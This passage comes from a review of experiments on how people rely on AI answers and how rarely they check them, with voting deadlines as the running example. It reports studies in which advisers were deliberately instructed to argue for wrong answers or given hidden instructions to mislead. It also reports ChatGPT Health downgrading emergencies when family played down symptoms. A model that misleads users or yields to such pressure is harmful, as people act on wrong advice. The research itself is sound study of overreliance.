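| Silence | 82% | 31% | 61% | 11% |
| Silence | 87% | 66% | 33% | 4% |
| Silence | 92% | 37% | 62% | 5% |
| Silence | 96% | 33% | 66% | 3% |

Students never stopped checking entirely, and still checked a third of silences when these were right 96% of the time. Checking also didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. The group whose alarms were right 46% of the time and whose silences were right 87% of the time checked more of both than any other group, and had done so from the first 25 rounds. Each group had only 25 people, so this one may just have happened to include more habitual checkers.

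The last column shows that higher accuracy can lead people to act on more errors. When 18% of alarms were right, students had mostly learned to check or ignore them, and only 5% of all alarms were both false and followed. When 57% were right, the aid made far fewer errors, but students trusted it so much more often that this share rose to 23%. The silences were all at least 75% right, and the share that were wrong and followed was generally lower when accuracy was higher. The alarms and silences do not form a single curve, because missing a threat may feel worse than reporting one that isn't there, and real threats were more common in some groups than in others.

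Schuler could also compare the students with a careful user, using a rule very like *e*\*. Students lost an average of 3.97 joystick points in rounds when they checked, and a correct report earned five points at most. A check would therefore pay only if the aid was wrong more than 79% of the time, and then it would be better still to do the opposite of what the aid indicated. By this calculation, nobody should have checked anything. (The estimate of the cost is rough, since students chose when to check, and those who checked often may have been worse with the joystick anyway.)

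The students moved towards that ideal slowly. In the first 25 rounds, 59 of the 125 checked more than 90% of alarms. In the last 25, 45 still did, while 20 followed more than 90% of alarms without checking. They seem to have begun with a habit and changed it as they saw their scores. The students who checked nearly every alarm resemble the people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who looked up every trivia answer, although the students had a score that showed them how many points they lost by checking.

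### Whether people find out that an answer was wrong

Chatbot users are rarely told how accurate the answers they get have been. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and answered those five again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four of the five, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

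In the third of their four experiments, the fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the adviser's answer to it was always wrong. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer after seeing the advice. Some participants had learned the correct answer after each question, and others had not.

| | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
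|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. But two-thirds of those who had seen the adviser be right four times gave up a right answer for its wrong one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

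People asking about a deadline are usually less sure of themselves than that. The first two experiments ended with a question that the participant had little confidence in answering, and the adviser got it right about half of the time. When participants had received feedback, 95% adopted the adviser's answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them and 61% if it had been right on none. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's earlier accuracy made little difference.

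People noticed some of the false claims. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions changed their minds 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. Afterwards, they also rated the adviser that was always wrong as having made more errors. But this did not make them more careful on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject a single claim, but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable unless someone confirms that it was wrong.

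Reliance also began high. In the fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI adviser on the first question switched to its answer. After the adviser had given four right answers, 90% of those who disagreed switched. This was not a clear increase, though a comparison that accounted for how often the adviser was right did find a rise. After two right answers and two wrong ones, 55% switched. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems is mostly "lost rather than gained". This is the opposite of the usual account, in which people check a new tool carefully at first and relax as it proves reliable.

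These experiments measured reliance but could not measure checking, because the researchers told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers. The adviser was probably more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot that has made a mistake, because the researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers as effectively as possible.

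Even so, the results are discouraging for voting questions, because users seldom find out whether a chatbot was right about something like a rule for provisional ballots. They judge its accuracy by everyday questions, such as those about recipes and restaurants, where they soon find out that it is usually right. They may then trust it just as much about a voting rule that changed last year.

### Telling people how accurate a system is

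Someone who cannot learn *e* from experience could be given a figure instead. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Yin and colleagues (2019), in which people relied more on a system when its stated accuracy was higher, and by Yu and colleagues (2016), in which observed accuracy had a similar effect. The systems in those experiments gave advice in simpler forms than a chatbot conversation.

Telling people how reliable an aid is does not always change how they use it. Schuler describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues on an aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. People who knew how often its messages were right relied on it more appropriately. But Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that correct or false statements about an aid that was 75% reliable made no difference to how often people followed it over two or four days of use. In one of Schuler's own experiments, people with reliability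 information adapted only slightly faster than those without it.

Some people also underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that they expect machines to be perfect and so react strongly to any mistake. That could help explain why Schuler's students checked so much, and it fits Jones and colleagues' experiments, where reliance dropped after visible errors. When errors stay hidden, the same expectation would lead people to rely on the aid more and check it less.

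An overall accuracy figure would be of limited use to a voter. AI Overviews got 91% of Oumi's trivia questions right, but someone in Phoenix could not use that figure to judge how far to trust an answer about fixing a problem with a ballot signature.

### No evidence for a single threshold

None of these experiments with AI advice both varied accuracy in small steps and recorded whether people looked elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues recorded lookups, but their chatbot's accuracy was fixed at 50%. The AI advice was right 70% of the time in Pak and colleagues' quiz and 80% of the time in the mazes. Jones and colleagues varied accuracy, but only among 0%, 50% and 100%, and did not allow lookups. These results can't be combined into one curve because the tasks, the effort of checking and the measures all differ.

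The research also doesn't cover the accuracy range that matters most. In the larger 2026 audits, between 82% and 88% of voting answers were neither inaccurate nor outdated, and the best models did better. Designers and election officials would want to know whether people check less at 99% accuracy than at 95% or 90%. Schuler's results for silences come closest, but they are about students glancing at pictures during a ten-second game.

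There is also good reason to doubt that a single threshold exists. By the formula, even perfectly careful people would stop checking at different error rates, depending on the question and the effort of looking up the answer. People also differ in their habits and in how much they trust chatbots, so at the same error rate one person may check while another doesn't.

### When higher accuracy lets more errors through

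People tend to check AI answers less as accuracy rises, so a more accurate system could in principle leave them worse informed. This would happen if the undetected error rate rose. That rate is *e* × (1 − *k*), where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *k* is the share of wrong answers that users catch.

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and users catch 95% of the errors, so 0.5% of all answers contain undetected errors. The provider then reduces the error rate to 2%, but users relax and catch only half of the errors. The undetected error rate doubles to 1%, because errors fell to a fifth of their earlier level while the share that users miss rose tenfold, from 5% to 50%. Users would still have to catch 75% of the errors to keep the undetected rate at 0.5%.

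The example depends on users being extremely good at catching errors before the improvement. If they caught only 25%, as in the invented example in the first section, the undetected error rate would start at 7.5%. After the improvement, it could not exceed 2%, even if users caught no errors.

| Errors before | Caught before | Undetected before | Errors after | Caught after | Undetected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
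| 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 2% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 7.5% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.8% | 40% | 1.08% |

The evidence on reading suggests that most users are closer to the 25% than to the 95%. In the earlier experiments, people who could judge an answer only by reading it rejected at most about a third of the wrong ones. If they catch roughly the same share in ordinary use, any improvement that removes more than a third of the errors will let fewer through, even if everyone stops checking. For example, if 12% of answers are wrong and users catch a third of those, 8% still get through, so an error rate below 8% would be better even with no checking.

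The average rate of undetected errors can fall even as some users become worse off. Suppose half of all users check everything and catch 90% of errors, while the other half only read the answers and catch 10%. With an error rate of 10%, the undetected error rate is 1% for the checkers and 9% for the readers, an average of 5%. If the error rate falls to 2% and the checkers also only read, the undetected error rate becomes 1.8% for everyone. The average is much lower, but the people who used to check are now almost twice as likely to act on a wrong answer.

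*k* may also fall even when people check as much as before, if the errors that are easiest to spot disappear first. This does no harm by itself, because removing errors that users would have caught doesn't change the undetected error rate.

Small improvements are more likely to backfire than large ones. In the last row of the table, errors fall only from 2% to 1.8%, and a modest drop in the share that users catch is enough to cancel the gain. A company could cause that drop by advertising the upgrade as a big step forward.

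## Do people check more when the answer matters?

People might skim an AI answer about a film but take more care over one that could lose them their vote. The formula in the previous section implies that they should, because a larger loss makes checking worthwhile at a lower error rate. In experiments, people become more careful when money depends on their answers, but they still accept most of the AI's errors.

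### What people say about important questions

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of chatbot users said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example at work or when making a big decision. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but reported only 70–80% trust when the information had to be correct. Another relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex subjects they knew little about. The true share may be higher, because the questions were open-ended and these users raised the point themselves. The survey recorded only what users said, so it cannot show whether they looked anything up.

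The same caution may partly explain why few voters plan to ask chatbots about politics, but those who avoid chatbots can still see AI answers in ordinary search results.

### Paying people to be right

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effects of stakes and of AI answers that people hadn't asked for. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. If the model had been reliable, following its advice would have been sensible, and the researchers would have learned little about overreliance.

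In the first two experiments, nothing depended on the answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 6% and 3% among people who could ask the AI. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests in the first experiment, so the researchers used recorded wrong answers in all later experiments.

In the third experiment, half of the 812 participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Everyone also rated their confidence. Without these payments, people who had no AI reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. Those with AI reported 76 and got 10% right.

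Payments did not clearly make people say "I don't know" more often in that experiment. The researchers had mentioned the money only once, and asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing. In the fourth experiment, with 843 people, they dropped the confidence question and showed the payment rule beside every question. The table shows the results, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

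| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. They also got more questions right and said "I don't know" more often. But they still answered about three-quarters of the questions wrong, more than twice the share among paid participants without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of payments on "I don't know" answers, but they found no clear sign of this. Payments raised the share of these answers by a few percentage points with or without AI.

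In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. People said "I don't know" to 1% of questions without payments and 7% with them, while people who saw no AI answers said it to 35% and 39%. Unrequested answers therefore had much the same effect as requested ones. Of the five experiments, this one is the most like a search summary, although a search page also has links below the summary that might contradict it.

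### What ten cents can show about a vote

Under the payment rule, someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

An answer is therefore worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI reported an average of 74 out of 100, so they thought answering was worthwhile, but they got 17% right. In the next experiment, the averages in the table imply that paid participants with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions, while those without AI lost about 3 cents.

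The payments made mistakes more expensive, but people remained almost as sure of their answers. The same could happen with voting. A voter who is certain the deadline is Tuesday has no reason to look it up, however much she values her vote. In the formula for when to check, her loss *L* is large, but she believes the error rate *e* is almost zero.

Ten cents is a poor substitute for a vote, and a larger loss might make people far more careful. But the payments were not trivial compared with the base payment of 30 pence, since six right answers earned an extra 60 cents. Participants in the last two experiments also saw a reminder of the stakes beside every question, which voters using a chatbot don't get.

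The AI's poor accuracy also limits the comparison. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people are as quick to stop answering "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. If they are, that would often be an improvement, because they would be giving a correct answer instead. The researchers also did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere, so the experiments show how stakes affect reliance on AI but not whether higher stakes make people more likely to check another source.

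### Reasoning problems with planted errors

Payments had a larger effect in an experiment that also told people when they were wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

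Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was instructed to give the right answer and 32% when it was instructed to give the wrong one, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also reported more confidence than people without it (77% compared with 65%).

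The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% versus 75%), but followed fewer of its right ones (67% versus 80%). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced the share of puzzles solved despite a wrong AI answer, from 20% to 12%. A voter who asks for her polling place an hour before it closes may be under similar pressure.

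In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payments or feedback, and followed 92% of its right answers, compared with 88%.

People became more selective, which is better than the general caution that some interventions produce. Their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (*d′*) rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. If voters improved as much when using a chatbot with a 12% error rate, they would miss errors in 6.9% of its answers instead of 9.6%.

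There are several reasons to expect less from voters. Shaw and Nave tested payments and feedback only together, and the feedback, which voters seldom get in time, may have produced much of the effect, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Like the mazes, the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, whereas a voter has to look up a deadline. Shaw and Nave told online participants, including everyone in the third experiment, not to use outside aids, so again the results do not show whether people would have looked anything up.

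Even the group given payments and feedback solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% of those they faced without it. Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and a different wrong answer 7% of the time.

People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, another sign of the strong individual checking habits that Yazan and colleagues found.

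### Advice that contradicts one's own judgement

People can also follow AI advice at their own expense when they have evidence against it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck studied this in *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), using a game played for money. Their earlier outline, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), explains the rules. One player either keeps a sum of money or gives all of it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then either keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over $2 therefore ends up with either $3 or nothing.

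In one round, players received advice based on the new partner's past decisions, with a label attributing it to an AI or a human expert. Players couldn't predict the partner's choice with certainty, so the outline instead proposes looking for excessive trust by comparing the advice people follow with their own intuitions and with the choices of players who received no advice.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that just knowing advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often at a cost to themselves and others. Having money at risk was evidently not enough to prevent this. A voter who remembers the correct deadline could likewise accept a chatbot's wrong one, although participants in the study were guessing a partner's next move, not recalling a fact.

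### Medical questions

Medicine is the best-studied subject on which wrong AI answers can do serious harm. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

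The models identified conditions well when the researchers gave them the full cases directly, but most of that success disappeared when members of the public used them.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.9% on average |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

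Part of the first drop came from participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

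The second drop occurred because participants often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% relevant. Asked to explain their choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions.

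Participants who used AI were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3%.

Bean and colleagues did not directly test whether high stakes make people careful. The cases were invented, participants received £2.25 and nobody's health was at risk. The study also did not compare serious cases with trivial questions. Much of the loss came from people failing to use correct suggestions rather than failing to catch wrong ones.

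Voters may also leave out information that a chatbot needs. An Ohio voter who asks where to vote may not mention that she moved last month, because she doesn't know that it matters. The chatbot may then give her the rule for people who haven't moved. The audits would not detect this problem, because their questions already include the relevant facts. The problem should be much less common with simple questions, such as the date of Election Day, because the answer doesn't depend on the voter's circumstances.

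Doctors handle the same problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. A good election clerk likewise asks a caller whether she has moved or already requested a mail ballot.

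### Newer models without real users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Current models have more knowledge and may be better at getting missing details from users. That could reduce the first drop in the table, but people would still have to recognise and act on the right suggestion.

Tests of newer models only partly answer this question because they don't include users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 medical scenarios. As its title indicates, the way researchers present a case can affect how often a model appears to underestimate the urgency. Of the three models tested in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave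 the most acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases.

Another evaluation suggests that the opinions of people around a user can influence a chatbot's answer. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, underestimated more than half of emergencies, recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. A voter who writes "my neighbour says I have until Tuesday" might influence a chatbot in the same way.

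Simulated users are no substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had AI models play the patients instead of human participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the simulated results did not predict which cases real people would find difficult. An election office that tests a chatbot only with simulated voters could therefore get too favourable a result.

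### The missing comparison with trivial questions

None of this shows whether people take more care with answers about voting than with answers about restaurants. The studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed don't show it either, because none of them varied the subject matter. If participants in a purely medical study checked a lot, the subject, the instructions or the wording of the answers might have made them careful.

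In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), which the review lists, people looked for medical information with an AI search engine whose wrong answers expressed uncertainty either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally. The experiment can show whether the wording matters for medical questions, but not whether people would have been less careful when looking up films.

None of the 18 studies in the review's table involved questions about voting logistics. The closest is an experiment in which people debated political topics with GPT-4. It measured changes of opinion and planted no false information. As far as this review goes, the idea that voters will take extra care with a deadline is therefore an assumption.

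To take extra care, people would also need to realise that an important answer is at risk of being wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence from office work that even experts may struggle to tell which tasks AI does poorly. A voter who cares a great deal about her ballot can still assume that a chatbot will get a simple fact like a deadline right.

A suitable experiment would give the same people AI answers about voting deadlines and about something trivial, such as shop opening times. Both sets would need the same error rate, similar wording and equally accessible official pages. The researchers would log whether people opened those pages, as Yazan and colleagues did for trivia, and whether they found the error and changed their answer. If people checked more deadlines than opening times, the subject would be the most likely reason.

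Making the stakes real would be harder. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants. Researchers could show false deadlines to people who are actually registering to vote, but they would have to correct the deadlines before anyone acted on them. They would also have to hide the purpose of the experiment until the end, because participants who knew that some deadlines were false would have more reason to check them than ordinary voters do.

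## Do citations, warnings and confidence signals help people catch errors?

Even when companies can't make an AI answer right, they can add links to sources, a warning about mistakes, or a colour that marks doubtful words. In experiments, a few such aids have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. More often, they have raised or lowered people's trust in all answers, whether right or wrong.

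### Links to sources

A link should make checking easy, because the reader can open the page and compare it with the answer. It may also make an answer look well researched to readers who never open it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links and explanations on 308 people. Participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta also answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Each AI answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

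| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

With no aid, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the false answer usually seemed more plausible. Links alone reversed this pattern. People accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so they had become better at telling them apart, not just more cautious. When the links came with an explanation, people accepted almost as many wrong answers as with no aid.

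Even with links alone, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. They opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet people who opened one beside a wrong answer still gave that answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who opened none. Because people chose whether to click, part of this difference may come from who clicks. Links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

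In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including inflation and adult vaccines. People trusted the text more when it included references, and invented or broken links raised trust as much as valid ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that citations, even random ones, raised trust in a chatbot's answers. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, either because they found problems or because distrustful people check more.

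These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, because neither trust experiment measured whether people caught errors, and someone who trusts a true answer with a broken link has not been misled about the answer. But a link can evidently make an answer more credible even if nobody reads the linked page. The links in Kim and colleagues' study also led to better pages than a voter may get, since an outdated answer may cite an equally outdated page.

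### Explanations and excerpts

A visible flaw in an explanation can help people notice a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not test whether a similar slip would lead people to reject a right answer.

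An AI answer can include an outdated voting rule without contradicting itself. When an answer has no visible mistake, an explanation mostly makes it more persuasive. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave AI explanations to novice medical students in a trial with 111 participants. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them.

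Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared an AI explanation with the evidence itself. They asked 162 people to judge 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the statements were false. For example, one moved a Scottish study to Alberta. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the statement's wording, and a third saw an AI's explanation of why the statement was right. (The researchers had told the AI to justify every statement, but it sometimes objected to false ones.)

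| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | False statements caught | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the statements were false. They show why Irons and colleagues found no clear difference in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% in all three groups. The AI explanation mainly made people more willing to accept statements, true or false, so they missed many more errors but also rejected fewer true statements. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.8, compared with 1.9 for people given the paragraphs and 2.0 for people given the full article.

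A missed error about a voting deadline does more harm than a needless doubt. Undetected errors made up about 18% of all statements with the AI explanation, 8% with the full article and 6% with the paragraphs.

All three groups did better than most people in the reading experiments, but their task was to check, and the researchers excluded data from people who seldom or never opened the evidence. The experiment therefore shows how well people use evidence once they look at it, but not how many people would look.

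Accuracy also depended on the kind of statement. For simple facts, such as a study's location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with the AI explanation, and possibly better than those with the paragraphs. A voting deadline resembles the simple facts. The forms of ID that a state accepts are a list, and a short excerpt could leave some of them out.

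Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links and explanations have different effects because a link makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues fit this idea, since the explanations that helped were the ones that were easy to check.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A general warning is the easiest aid to add, because the same sentence can go under every answer. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 medical students diagnosed three cases, choosing between two possibilities each time. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. One group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and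 15.3% without it.

The title overstates the result. Students followed the advice so rarely that a warning could hardly have made them follow it less. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so there was no clear error to catch. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from about half to more than two and a half times the odds of changing a diagnosis.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same warning at the end of a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics. The warning had no clear effect on people's trust in AI or on how far they agreed with the article's claims. A longer passage before the article, explaining why AI systems produce errors, lowered people's trust in AI in general, but the article still influenced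 them about as much.

In their second experiment, correcting the article's content reduced its influence, but only the correction and the earlier passage together removed it entirely. An argument about tax policy is very different from a wrong date, but a voter can likewise distrust AI without doubting a particular statement.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best result for a general warning. In the study, 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Depending on their group, they saw the advice unchanged, with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as a hint that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the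 advice differed from their first answer.

| Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Hint only | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

With highlighting or hints, people rejected more wrong advice but also seemed to reject more right advice. The reminder was the only aid that clearly improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on the logic questions, not when people estimated the number of beans. This result (*p* = 0.04) could be a fluke, because Bo and colleagues made many comparisons. They warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see constantly, and each participant in the experiment saw it only four times.

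Experience outside the laboratory gives little reason to expect more. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations, which listed 1,434 cases worldwide by May 2026. Lawyers have strong professional reasons to check a citation before filing it. (The database can't show how many lawyers did check and caught the error.)

Training doesn't fully protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors did worse than the others. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the errors' effect.

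### Showing how confident the model is

A confidence signal can differ from one answer to the next, so it could show people which answers most need checking. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues gave some evidence that this can work, at least when the uncertainty a model expresses matches its actual confidence. The wording also matters. In the 2024 experiment on medical searches described earlier, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while impersonal statements of uncertainty had less effect.

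*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying confidence. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could open the AI's links or use a Google search panel. One group saw no confidence signal. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw red shading on uncertain words, and the fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

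| Display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved people's accuracy. Shading words to mark them as doubtful raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, though a designer might expect it to lower agreement.

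People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

People who saw the diagram searched less, but some of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary. When the AI's answer was wrong, they searched 34% of the time, compared with only 16% when it was right. People without a display searched about equally often in both cases. The diagram may therefore have helped people decide when to search, but it didn't lead them to more right answers.

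The confidence scores were part of the problem, because language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept such cases because real systems produce them. Confidence scores may be especially misleading for outdated voting rules, since a model trained on years of pages with the old Arizona deadline could well assign that deadline a high probability. No experiment here tested this.

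Some confidence signals also reduce trust without encouraging people to check. Li and Aral coloured the text of AI answers to show how certain the model was of each part. People trusted the coloured answers less, clicked less and spent less time on them. Li and Aral conclude that this happens whether the model's confidence is high or low, but they never showed an answer with only high-confidence colouring, so everyone who saw coloured answers saw some text marked as doubtful.

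Highlighting reduced overreliance in the second car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues. The choice depended on a few measurements, so highlighting one of them probably gave shoppers something specific to look up. Highlighting could work the same way for dates in voting answers, provided that it marks the incorrect date and not a harmless word beside it.

### Warnings about particular weaknesses

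A warning can also name the type of case in which a system often fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people who identified satellite images, birds or fake reviews. One group worked alone, and a second had an AI described as 90% accurate. A third had the same AI and also saw a note on the 10 of 30 items that belonged to types on which it did much worse. The note gave the AI's accuracy for that type.

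These notes improved accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's errors on items with a note and relied on the AI more for the rest, where it was usually right. A general warning can't increase reliance in this way, because it casts the same doubt on every answer. People's ratings of their trust in the AI did not change significantly, which also suggests that the notes did more than make people distrust it.

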